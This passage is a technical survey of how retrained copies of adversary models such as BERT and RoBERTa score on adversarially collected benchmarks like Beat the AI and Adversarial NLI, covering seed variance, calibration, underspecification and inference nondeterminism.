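Here too, the spread between the copies' scores can't show which of the three distributions is right. If luck on one question is independent of luck on another, the distributions give standard deviations of between 10 and 12 questions, which are too close to tell apart with only ten runs.

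Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, which measured p(x) for BERT on a different task, MNLI, an ordinary natural language inference dataset with three labels. They pretrained ten models of each of five sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, for 50 models per size. On most questions, the models were always right or always wrong, but a sizable minority of questions fell in between. That fits a U-shaped curve and counts against the idea that every failed question has the same probability of being failed again. It doesn't show that the Beta curve is accurate near zero, where accuracy matters most after five or ten failures.

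The model's success rate on an individual question remains uncertain after more attempts than one might expect from the averages. At 95% confidence, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%, while ten failures in ten attempts rule out rates above 26%.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem after many more failures, using repeated answers from one language model, Qwen3-8B, instead of retrained copies. The model failed 25 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, on all 128 attempts at each. In another 128 attempts per problem, the unchanged model solved seven of the 25, each exactly once. Over 110 such comparisons, it solved 17.6% of the problems it had previously failed every time.

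Some researchers count a problem as newly learned if a model fails it on every attempt before training and solves it at least once afterward. By that rule, a model that had learned nothing would appear to have improved. Requiring two correct answers doesn't fully prevent this. Over the 110 comparisons, the untrained model still passed the stricter test on 5.8% of the problems, although the test had initially removed all seven cases.

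### How much copies disagree on ordinary questions

The formula also predicts how well a retrained copy would do on the examples that one model got wrong in an ordinary test set. Zhong and colleagues split BERT's average error into parts, including the variance due to the fine-tuning seed. For copies that share a pretrained starting point, that variance is exactly E[p(1 − p)]. Dividing it by the average error gives a copy's expected score on the original's failures.

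| BERT size | Error on MNLI | Variance from fine-tuning | Copy's expected score on the original's failures | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 0.036 | 14% | 0.81 |
| Small | 23.2% | 0.036 | 16% | 0.80 |
| Medium | 21.1% | 0.040 | 19% | 0.76 |
| Base | 18.7% | 0.043 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Large | 16.1% | 0.043 | 27% | 0.68 |

Larger BERTs make fewer errors, but the fine-tuning seed accounts for a larger share of them, so a copy would recover more of a larger model's failures. If the same held for other models, we would learn less from a zero score about a strong adversary than about a weak one. That is uncertain, because the trend comes from one family of models on one task. Beat the AI doesn't show it, since RoBERTa's copies recovered less than BERT's.

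The estimated ρ of 0.68 for BERT-Large is close to the 0.64 from Beat the AI. The agreement may be a coincidence, given how rough the Beat the AI figure is and how different the tasks are. But the MNLI estimate doesn't have the same weaknesses, because it uses one measure throughout and nobody wrote the questions to fool these models.

### Disagreement and test error

Work on image classifiers suggests that copies might recover much more. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds. The two networks disagreed with each other about as often as either one was wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, networks that differed only in their initial values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. This is surprising because networks trained on the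 same data could easily have made the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates must be equal on average if the copies, taken together, are calibrated. Calibration means that the share of copies giving a label matches the chance that the label is correct. For example, if 70% of the copies label each photograph in some group as a cat, then 70% of those photographs are cats.

The proof for two labels starts with all the questions on which a share q of the copies choose label A and the rest choose label B.

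- Two copies disagree if one picks A and the other picks B, in either order, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, A is correct for a share q of these questions, and a copy gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. B is correct for the remaining 1 − q, and a copy gets those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q).

The two rates match for every value of q, and so they match overall.

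Whichever label is correct, p(1 − p) equals q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. A fresh copy of a calibrated two-label model should therefore correctly answer half of the questions the original failed. Jordan used the same relation to predict how much test scores vary between runs, and also proved a lower limit for k labels, which implies that a copy of a calibrated model should score at least 1/k on the retained questions.

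Because MNLI has three labels, retrained copies of a calibrated model should correctly answer at least a third of the questions the original got wrong. Copies of fine-tuned BERT-Large would correctly answer only 27% of them. The copies also disagreed with each other on just 8.6% of all questions, about half their error rate of 16.1%. These models must therefore not be calibrated, and the low disagreement means that they give the same wrong answers too often.

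One possible reason is that the models share a pretrained starting point. However, models that Zhong and colleagues pretrained with different seeds disagreed only slightly more, on 10.1% of the questions. How the runs differ may matter too. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), agreement between fine-tuned language models predicted their accuracy on unfamiliar data better when the models started with different random output layers than when they differed only in the order of their training examples.

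The theory predicts little about reading comprehension. A passage has hundreds of possible answers, so a lower limit of 1/k is close to zero. There is also little reason to expect the model to be calibrated on questions that annotators wrote to make it give a wrong answer.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raised a more general objection. They showed with a shorter proof that the equality between disagreement and error follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that calibration holds. Checking that assumption on a new dataset requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

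Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 image classifiers and found that calibration was worse on images the networks disagreed about more, and worse still on images from a different source. The assumption is therefore least reliable on difficult or unfamiliar material, which is what adversarial benchmarks contain.

Disagreement can still help compare models when calibration fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports large calibration errors on two shifted image datasets, but ranking models there by how much their copies agreed nearly reproduced their ranking by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but not to predict what a copy will score on another model's failures.

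Jordan found that all seeds usually produce equally good models, with two exceptions. These were fine-tuning BERT-Large, where some seeds gave clearly worse models than others, and testing on data unlike the training data. Both could apply to Beat the AI. The formula μ(1 − ρ) would still hold, because it requires only that the original and the copy be independent on each question; a copy's errors on different questions may be correlated. But if some copies are better than others overall, individual scores can differ greatly from the expected score, and a single retraining run may be misleading.

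## Why two training runs disagree on single questions

A retrained copy of BERT starts from the same pretrained weights as the original and trains on the same examples, yet it ends up with different answers to some questions. Fine-tuning leaves several things to chance:

- The output layer. Its starting values are random. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used BERT-Large, where this layer holds 2,048 of 340 million weights. But every correction to the other weights passes back through it, so a different output layer pushes them in a different direction from the start.
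- The order of examples. The model adjusts its weights after each small batch, which was 16 examples in these experiments. Each adjustment depends on the weights that the earlier batches produced, so a new order leads to new weights.
- Dropout. At each training step, the program sets a random share of the model's internal values to zero, here 10%, so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.
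- Rounding. Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Some training operations add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, which can vary even when every seed is fixed.

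Any one of these effects, including rounding, seems to produce most of the variation by itself. Dodge and colleagues combined 25 output layers with 25 data orders, which gave 625 runs on each of three small datasets. On RTE, one of these datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points over all runs. When they fixed either the output layer or the order and varied only the other, it was still 6.6 or 6.7. If the two had contributed equally and independently, fixing one would have reduced the standard deviation to about 4.9.

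Pretraining shows a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in final loss (the model's average prediction error) of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105, though each reported figure comes from only five models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which low-level differences in hardware and software caused about as much variation as a new seed.

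Two training runs probably disagree on single questions because training amplifies small differences. A slightly different weight changes the next update slightly, and after thousands of steps the two models are about as far apart as if they had started with a larger difference. A team that wants to test its adversary model again later should therefore save the weights, because the seed alone may not reproduce them.

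Researchers also mean different things by "seed". In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), for example, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but a coding oversight left the examples in the same order in every run. The reported spread is therefore a lower bound, though it is probably close to the full spread if varying one source of randomness produces nearly as much spread as varying all of them.

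Some runs fail. On Dodge's three small datasets, which have between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples, some models did little better than always guessing the most common label. This still happens. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.697 with a standard deviation of 0.139 over ten RoBERTa runs on one dataset. But on Dodge's largest dataset, with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points. SQuAD's training set is larger still, and the BERT copies in *Beat the AI* scored within a narrow range, so failed runs probably don't explain their disagreements.

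### Many changed answers, little change in the average

A model that chooses between labels gives each one a probability and returns the most probable. Suppose one copy gives "entailment" 49% and "neutral" 47%, and another copy gives them 47% and 49%. The answer changes even though each probability has moved by only two percentage points. The same shift would not change the answer to a question where one label had 95%. Reading-comprehension models choose between stretches of the passage in much the same way, so their answers can also change when two candidates have similar scores.

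McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the output layer's initial values and the order of examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out questions. All 100 copies answered 6,526 of the questions correctly, and all 100 got 526 wrong. On the remaining 2,763 questions, 28% of the total, some copies were right and others were wrong.

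On eight questions, exactly half of the copies were right. In one of these, the context is that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries attended a gathering, and the hypothesis is that 152 judges and lawyers showed up. The correct label is "neutral", since the context neither confirms nor rules out that number. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such questions lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the model switches its answer.

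Average accuracy barely changes between training runs because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. Zhong and colleagues found that two BERT-Base copies differed on about 8% of MNLI questions, while their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Out of 9,815 questions, the copies differed on about 785, but one got only about 10 more right than the other. For example, the first copy might be right on 398 questions that the second gets wrong, and wrong on 387 that the second gets right.

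If each question flips independently, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over N questions is

√(average of p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the share of copies that answer a given question correctly. For Zhong's BERT-Base models, which differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.053. The formula gives 0.23 percentage points, and the measured figure was 0.2. A stable overall score is therefore what one would expect even if hundreds of individual answers change from run to run.

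*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) shows how much this varies by task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large with five seeds on 13 tasks and measured how often pairs of copies gave the same answer. When a question has two possible answers and two copies disagree, exactly one is right, so on average each copy is wrong in half of the disagreements. Dividing half the disagreement rate by the error rate therefore gives the share of one copy's failures that another would answer correctly.

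| Task | Mean accuracy | Agreement between copies | Share of one copy's failures another would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 94.8% | 17% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 68.4% | 79.1% | 33% |
| COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect) | 73.2% | 67.6% | 60% |

On a benchmark of questions that one COPA model had failed, another copy would score 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on COPA also varied widely between seeds, so part of the 60% comes from more accurate runs correctly answering questions that less accurate runs had failed. The BoolQ figure is probably more typical of a well-trained model.

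### Underspecification

Near-ties explain scattered disagreements on ordinary questions. On unusual questions, copies can also differ in how they approach a whole type of problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new examples that resemble the training data. Similarly, x + y = 10 has many solutions, and the equation gives no basis for choosing among them.

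In natural language inference, for example, one model might use word order to work out who did what to whom, while another might answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the context. If both methods give the right label on nearly all the training examples, the training data doesn't determine which one a model learns, and the result may depend on the random seed.

McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 copies on HANS, a dataset of template-based sentence pairs, many of which get the wrong label from word matching. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, although they scored almost the same on MNLI.

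These copies also seem to fall into distinct groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers pictured training error as a landscape with valleys where error is low. The copies that relied on word matching lay in one valley, and those that used sentence structure lay in another. A different seed can therefore change many answers at once if it leads training into the other valley.

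D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their accuracy varied much more on most of the stress tests. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would have been a poor way to find one that handles word order.

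If the only cause were a problem in the training data that pushes every model toward the same mistake, identically trained models would all tend to make that mistake. Large differences between copies suggest instead that the data didn't determine the answer.

Adversarial annotators are likely to find questions that training gives little guidance on, because they look for questions on which the model's usual methods fail. In Beat the AI, for example, few of the questions collected against BiDAF had answers stated outright in the passage, so SQuAD training gave less guidance on how to answer them. An annotator who discovers that the model ignores word order can exploit this again on the next passage. The dataset would then contain many questions that exploit a habit another copy of the model might not have.

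Difficulty alone doesn't have this effect. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models with ten seeds each. Scores were fairly stable on SNLI-hard, a difficult subset of an ordinary inference test set, but much less stable on HANS and on a set of numerical reasoning questions.

### When questions flip together

To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. Let C be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For N questions,

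Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different questions. The first part measures how unstable the individual answers are. The second is large when the same runs tend to get the same groups of questions right. The table gives the square roots of both parts for BERT, in percentage points, ignoring the sign of the second.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of score | From individual answers | From answers that change together |
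|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| SQuAD | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences added (AddSent) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Individual answers were at least as stable on HANS as on MNLI in this sense. The extra variation on HANS came almost entirely from similar questions changing together, which happens easily when a template produces many versions of the same sentence. This tended to happen less in datasets drawn from natural text.

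The Beat the AI questions look more like natural text by this measure. The BERT copies' scores differ only slightly, and independent changes on single questions could explain all of that difference. Annotators may well have exploited habits peculiar to the original BERT, but each habit seems either to have affected only a small group of questions or to have been too rare among the copies to appear in ten runs.

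### New pretraining runs and newer models

The BERT and RoBERTa copies in Beat the AI all shared the original's pretrained weights. Repeating pretraining as well would probably make the copies differ more. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT-Base 25 times and fine-tuned each version five times. On MNLI, copies with the same pretraining agreed on 93.6% of questions, and copies with different pretraining agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS questions where word matching fails, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Pretraining thus matters more on the unusual questions, where fine-tuning does less to determine the answer.

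Later work found similar effects in models that generate text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models pretrained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that models differ most where the training data constrain their predictions least.

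Repeating the pretraining of a very large model is usually too expensive, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, so most recent evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually report. It is much less certain how often two separately trained frontier models would disagree on single questions.

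### Retraining, sampling and rounding

A language model can also give different answers to the same question without retraining. It writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program running it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

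Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested current models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four similar ones, and sampled six answers to each prompt. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but the chance of getting all 16 answers right, four to each prompt in a group, averaged 85.8%. Part of that drop comes from the changes in wording, so it doesn't measure random variation between samples alone.

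Rounding can change answers even at temperature zero. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the software may split long sums differently, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the sampling seed would not have helped, because the seed controls only the random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

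The changes in probability are tiny. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top token's probability typically varied by about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in a common low-precision number format, and by less than 0.1 points in a more precise format. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Long answers are more likely to differ because they contain many close choices, and one different token can change everything after it.

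| Source of change | Weights | Original BERT adversary, tested again | Language model that samples its answers, tested again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new seed | New | Not affected | Not affected |
| Sampling a new answer | Same | Not affected | Affected |
| Different rounding | Same | Affected only by near-ties | Affected |

When researchers retest the original BERT, they load its saved weights and switch dropout off. The model returns the stretch of text with the highest score rather than drawing an answer at random. Only rounding differences can change the result, and only if two stretches have almost equal scores. The original should therefore score zero on the benchmark again, or very nearly, so the 19% that its copies score comes from retraining.

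An adversary that samples its answers may get a question right on the second attempt after failing it on the first, even though its weights haven't changed. This is one possible reason why a model that helped to filter a benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam can still score above zero on it.

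## Weaknesses that survive retraining

Retrained copies of BERT still failed about four fifths of the questions that the original had failed. The cause could be something BERT models share, such as their pretraining, or the questions could have been hard for any model of the time. Testing other kinds of model on the same questions helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Other architectures on the same questions

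Bartolo and colleagues tested each of their three architectures on all three sets of test questions. The table below gives exact-match scores for models trained only on SQuAD, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the scores of people who did not write the questions.

| Questions collected against | BiDAF | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 11.6 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
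| BERT-Large | 8.6 | 24.4 | 31.3 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 8.3 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 58.7 |

BERT's score of 24.4 on its own questions is the higher of the paper's two figures for that test and comes from the same experiment as the other models' scores.

On each set, the original adversary scored zero and people scored around 60. Retrained copies of the adversary closed part of that gap, and the best other model closed more of it but still scored below people.

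| Adversary model | Recovered by retrained copies | Further points recovered by the best other model | Still short of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 11.6 | 37.3 | 13.7 |
| BERT-Large | 24.4 | 6.9 | 32.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.1 | 1.2 | 41.4 |

The questions collected against BiDAF were hard mainly for BiDAF. Those collected against RoBERTa were almost as hard for BERT as for new copies of RoBERTa, so little of their difficulty is specific to RoBERTa. But these are overall scores, and BERT and RoBERTa could score similarly while answering different questions correctly. In that case, fewer questions would be too hard for both.

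The models also differ in overall strength. On the questions collected against BiDAF, which neither BERT nor RoBERTa helped to select, RoBERTa led BERT by 2.5 points. It led by 6.9 on the questions collected against BERT and trailed by 1.2 on those collected against RoBERTa. Relative to the 2.5-point baseline, retrained copies of each architecture therefore seem to do about four points worse on questions collected against that architecture. The effect is small, and it is uncertain because 1.2 points is only 12 questions.

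BERT and RoBERTa are also a narrow sample of models. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT and differs mainly in its pretraining, and both learned the task from SQuAD. A weakness they share could come from their common design or from gaps in SQuAD.

Scores after adversarial training are another way to tell which model's weakness a question exposes. After training on SQuAD and all 30,000 adversarial training questions, RoBERTa scored 59.8 on the questions collected against BiDAF (58.2 according to the paper's text), close to the human score of 62.6. BiDAF scored only 17.1 on them after the same training. On the questions collected against RoBERTa, the best model score was BERT's 43.0, which was 15.7 points below the human score.

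As with BERT, much of RoBERTa's improvement did not depend on which model the added questions had beaten. Training on SQuAD plus the questions that had beaten BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on its own difficult questions from 16.1 to 31.9. Adding the questions that had beaten RoBERTa instead raised the score only slightly more, to 34.7.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected the questions for Adversarial NLI in three rounds, using a different adversary model in each to try to avoid depending on a single model.

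1. In round 1, the adversary was a single BERT-Large, the best they could train on MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. The contexts were short Wikipedia passages.
2. In round 2, they switched to RoBERTa-Large and added two sources of training data: the round 1 questions and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence. They trained several copies with different seeds, and a program picked one at random each time a worker submitted a hypothesis. The aim was to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of one copy.
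3. In round 3, they added the round 2 questions to the training data and again used several copies. They also added news, fiction, how-to instructions, transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, and passages from an older inference dataset.

Workers found the later models harder to fool. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed human checking fell from about 18% in round 1 to 8.0% in round 2. It was 8.6% in round 3, but only 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, so the new texts from other sources seem to have helped the workers. The test sets contain only confirmed failures, split equally among the three labels.

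| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 (adversary) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (adversary) | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (adversary) |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the selection rule kept only questions it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6 on those questions, well above chance but far below the 90.8 it scored on MNLI. Nie and colleagues didn't report results for a retrained BERT, so we can't tell which failures were bad luck in one BERT run and which reflect weaknesses of BERT models generally.

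The adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 could score above zero, because one copy might correctly answer a question that another got wrong. But they scored only about 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses that apply to the whole model class.

### Why scores below chance suggest shared mistakes

If copies of a model hadn't learned the answers and their guesses were spread evenly over the three labels, they would score about 33%. A score of 20% requires a bias toward wrong labels.

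If two retrained copies each score 20% on three-label questions, they must also often choose the same wrong label. On average, both are wrong on at least 64% of questions. Because there are only two wrong labels, they choose the same one at least half of those times, or on at least 32% of all questions. Two copies that guessed at random would choose the same wrong label on 22%.

But the ensembles in rounds 2 and 3 were not fresh copies. Each retained question had already beaten one member, which lowers the ensemble's score even if the members have nothing in common. Suppose there are M members, the program picks each one equally often, and the published score is their average. On 1/M of the questions, the member being scored is the one that failed, so it gets no credit. On the rest, it is in the same position as a fresh copy, whose expected score is s. The published score is then

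(1 − 1/M) × s.

Nie and colleagues wrote only that the ensemble had "several" members, and didn't explain how they scored it. The table shows what a fresh copy would score for different numbers of members.

| Members in the ensemble | Fresh copy's score, round 2 | Fresh copy's score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 30.6% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 22.7% |

With only two members, a fresh copy would score above chance, and the scores would no longer be evidence of shared mistakes. "Several" probably means at least three, in which case a fresh copy would still score below chance. But the correction could be larger if the score came from a majority vote. With three members, one has already failed, so the other two would usually both have to be right, and a fresh copy could score up to 44% in round 2.

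A later analysis makes the voting explanation less likely. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022) measured the probability that one randomly chosen member of each ensemble gave to the correct label. Depending on the type of question, this averaged 0.16 to 0.21 on round 2 and 0.20 to 0.25 on round 3. These are probabilities rather than accuracies, but they suggest that a single member's accuracy was about as low as the ensemble's published score.

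The best evidence comes from RoBERTa models that were not the adversary in the round being tested. They score between 24.2 and 25.4 on round 2 and between 22.0 and 22.4 on round 3. Questions were not selected for the test set based on these models' errors, so the selection rule can't have lowered their scores directly. With 1,000 questions, random guessing would rarely produce a score more than three points from 33, so these scores are clearly below chance. Nie and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for RoBERTa, although their own argument for it is incomplete.

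BERT also scored below chance, at 28.9 and 28.8, but by a smaller margin, so some of the mistakes are probably not specific to RoBERTa. However, all of these models were trained on SNLI and MNLI, so the cause may be those datasets rather than the models' design.

Another test by Nie and colleagues suggests that the contexts misled RoBERTa. They trained a version on SNLI and MNLI that saw only the hypothesis. It scored 29.4% on round 2 and 32.2% on round 3, close to chance. The ordinary version, which also saw the context, scored lower, at 25.4% and 22.1%. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce scores this low, but Williams and colleagues' expert disagreed with the key on only 2% to 3% of examples.

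### Weaknesses specific to RoBERTa

BERT and XLNet outperformed the RoBERTa adversaries on rounds 2 and 3, and Nie and colleagues also took this as evidence that the three pretrained language models have different weaknesses. The comparison is unfair because their BERT and XLNet had trained on questions from all three rounds, while each RoBERTa adversary had seen none from the round it was tested on.

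When both models were trained on the same data from all three rounds, RoBERTa led BERT by 16.4 points on round 1, but by only 0.6 on round 2 and 0.9 on round 3, where RoBERTa was the adversary. This supports a weaker version of the claim. As in Beat the AI, BERT and RoBERTa share many weaknesses, but the adversary's own architecture does somewhat worse than expected from its general strength.

GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, was not used to collect the questions. In the results Nie and colleagues published with the dataset, it scored 36.8 on round 1, 34.0 on round 2 and 40.2 on round 3. It was not fine-tuned on the task, so its scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's or RoBERTa's. Still, the order of difficulty differed between models, with round 3 the hardest for RoBERTa and the easiest for GPT-3.

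Training on the adversarial questions raised scores, but it is unclear how much the models learned about inference. RoBERTa trained on all the available data scored 44.4% on round 3, and a version that had the same training but never saw the contexts scored 42.8%. Most of the improvement from about 22% to 44.4% could come from patterns in how workers phrased their hypotheses. These patterns don't seem to be mainly the habits of particular workers, because RoBERTa's accuracy across the three rounds was 53.7% on all questions and 49.7% on questions by people who had written none of the training data.

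### Two scores of 19% with different meanings

The retrained BERT copies in Beat the AI scored 18.9% on questions the original had failed, which suggests that some of the original's failures were due to chance. The RoBERTa ensemble's score of 19.3% on round 2 of Adversarial NLI is evidence that its members shared mistakes.

Guessing scores almost nothing in reading comprehension but 33% in Adversarial NLI, so the results need a common scale. If 0 is the score from guessing and 100 is the model's usual score on ordinary questions, the BERT copies score about 25 (18.9 against a usual 74.8) and the RoBERTa ensemble about −24. The ensemble's score also includes answers from members that had already failed the question, whereas the BERT copies were all new.

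Retrained copies of BERT may still share many mistakes in reading comprehension. They got about 81% of the questions wrong, and they could all have chosen the same wrong answer each time. An accuracy score above chance doesn't rule that out.

### What the difficult questions require

Bartolo and colleagues labeled 100 validation questions from each of their datasets by the kind of comprehension each question required. The adversarial questions paraphrased the passage more often than SQuAD questions did. They also more often required outside knowledge or facts from different parts of the passage, and the share that did rose as the adversaries got stronger.

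Comparison questions followed the opposite pattern. They made up 11% of the sample collected against BiDAF, but only 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. These percentages are rough because each sample had only 100 questions. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons than the other two models. When each model had trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored 8.6 F1 on a set of DROP questions, most of which involve comparisons, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. Annotators probably found that comparisons fooled the stronger models less often.

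Williams and colleagues did a much larger analysis of Adversarial NLI. A linguist with ten years' training spent several hundred hours labeling all 3,200 development examples by the kinds of inference they involve. These examples come from the same rounds as the test sets but are separate from them. The linguist applied a label only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the correct answer, and an example could have several labels.

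| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: word meanings, negation, comparison, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: who or what a word refers to, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

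In one reasoning example, a news report describes a motorcyclist hitting a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The correct label in the answer key is "entailment", since lampposts don't normally move, but the model answered "neutral". In a tricky example from a story, Greg gives "all the information he felt comfortable" sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The label in the key is "contradiction", which assumes that "some" means "not all". The model answered "entailment", which a logician might accept because "some" in logic doesn't rule out "all".

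The labels for reasoning are less reliable than those for numbers. When a second expert relabeled 300 examples, the two experts agreed on whether numbers mattered in 89% of cases, but they agreed on reasoning in only 59%. The first expert marked 61 examples as needing an outside fact, and the second marked 174.

### Why number questions became less common

Williams and colleagues suggested that the share of number questions fell partly because the later adversaries had trained on the earlier rounds and become better at such questions. They also noted that the text sources had changed. Judging by their figures, the change in sources explains almost all of the drop.

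Most of the fall came in round 3, when Nie and colleagues introduced the new texts. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of all Wikipedia examples, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to instructions and 3.5% for fiction. The opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates, so they give workers more chances to write about numbers.

The Wikipedia figure of 39.7% covers 2,200 examples, with 1,000 from each of the first two rounds and 200 from the third. That percentage is about 873 examples, of which 408 are from round 1 and 385 from round 2. This leaves about 80 of the 200 examples in round 3, or 40%, which is close to the 40.8% in round 1.

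With only 200 examples, a fall of several points could go unnoticed. But there is little sign that workers relied less on numbers when the type of text stayed the same. They fooled the later models less often on Wikipedia overall, but those models had not become especially harder to fool with numbers.

### What later models still got wrong

Williams and colleagues also tested five newer models trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds. The best, ALBERT, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.65 to 0.77 on round 1, depending on the type of inference, and 0.50 to 0.58 on rounds 2 and 3. Difficulty depended more on the round than on the type of inference, so the type explains only part of what makes a question hard.

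The models still struggled with outside facts, coreference, negation and changes in word order, even though these finer types were common enough that the models had probably seen many examples in training. They also struggled with some rarer types, including counting, idioms and implied meaning, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples.

The five models tended to make the same mistakes. Any two models' answers correlated at 0.54 to 0.65, while each model's answers correlated with the answer key at only 0.36 to 0.47. If two models each had a correlation of 0.4 with the key and made unrelated errors, their correlation with each other would be about 0.16. The models therefore agreed much more than their correct answers alone would explain. Their architectures may not be the reason, though, since all five had trained on the same inference data.

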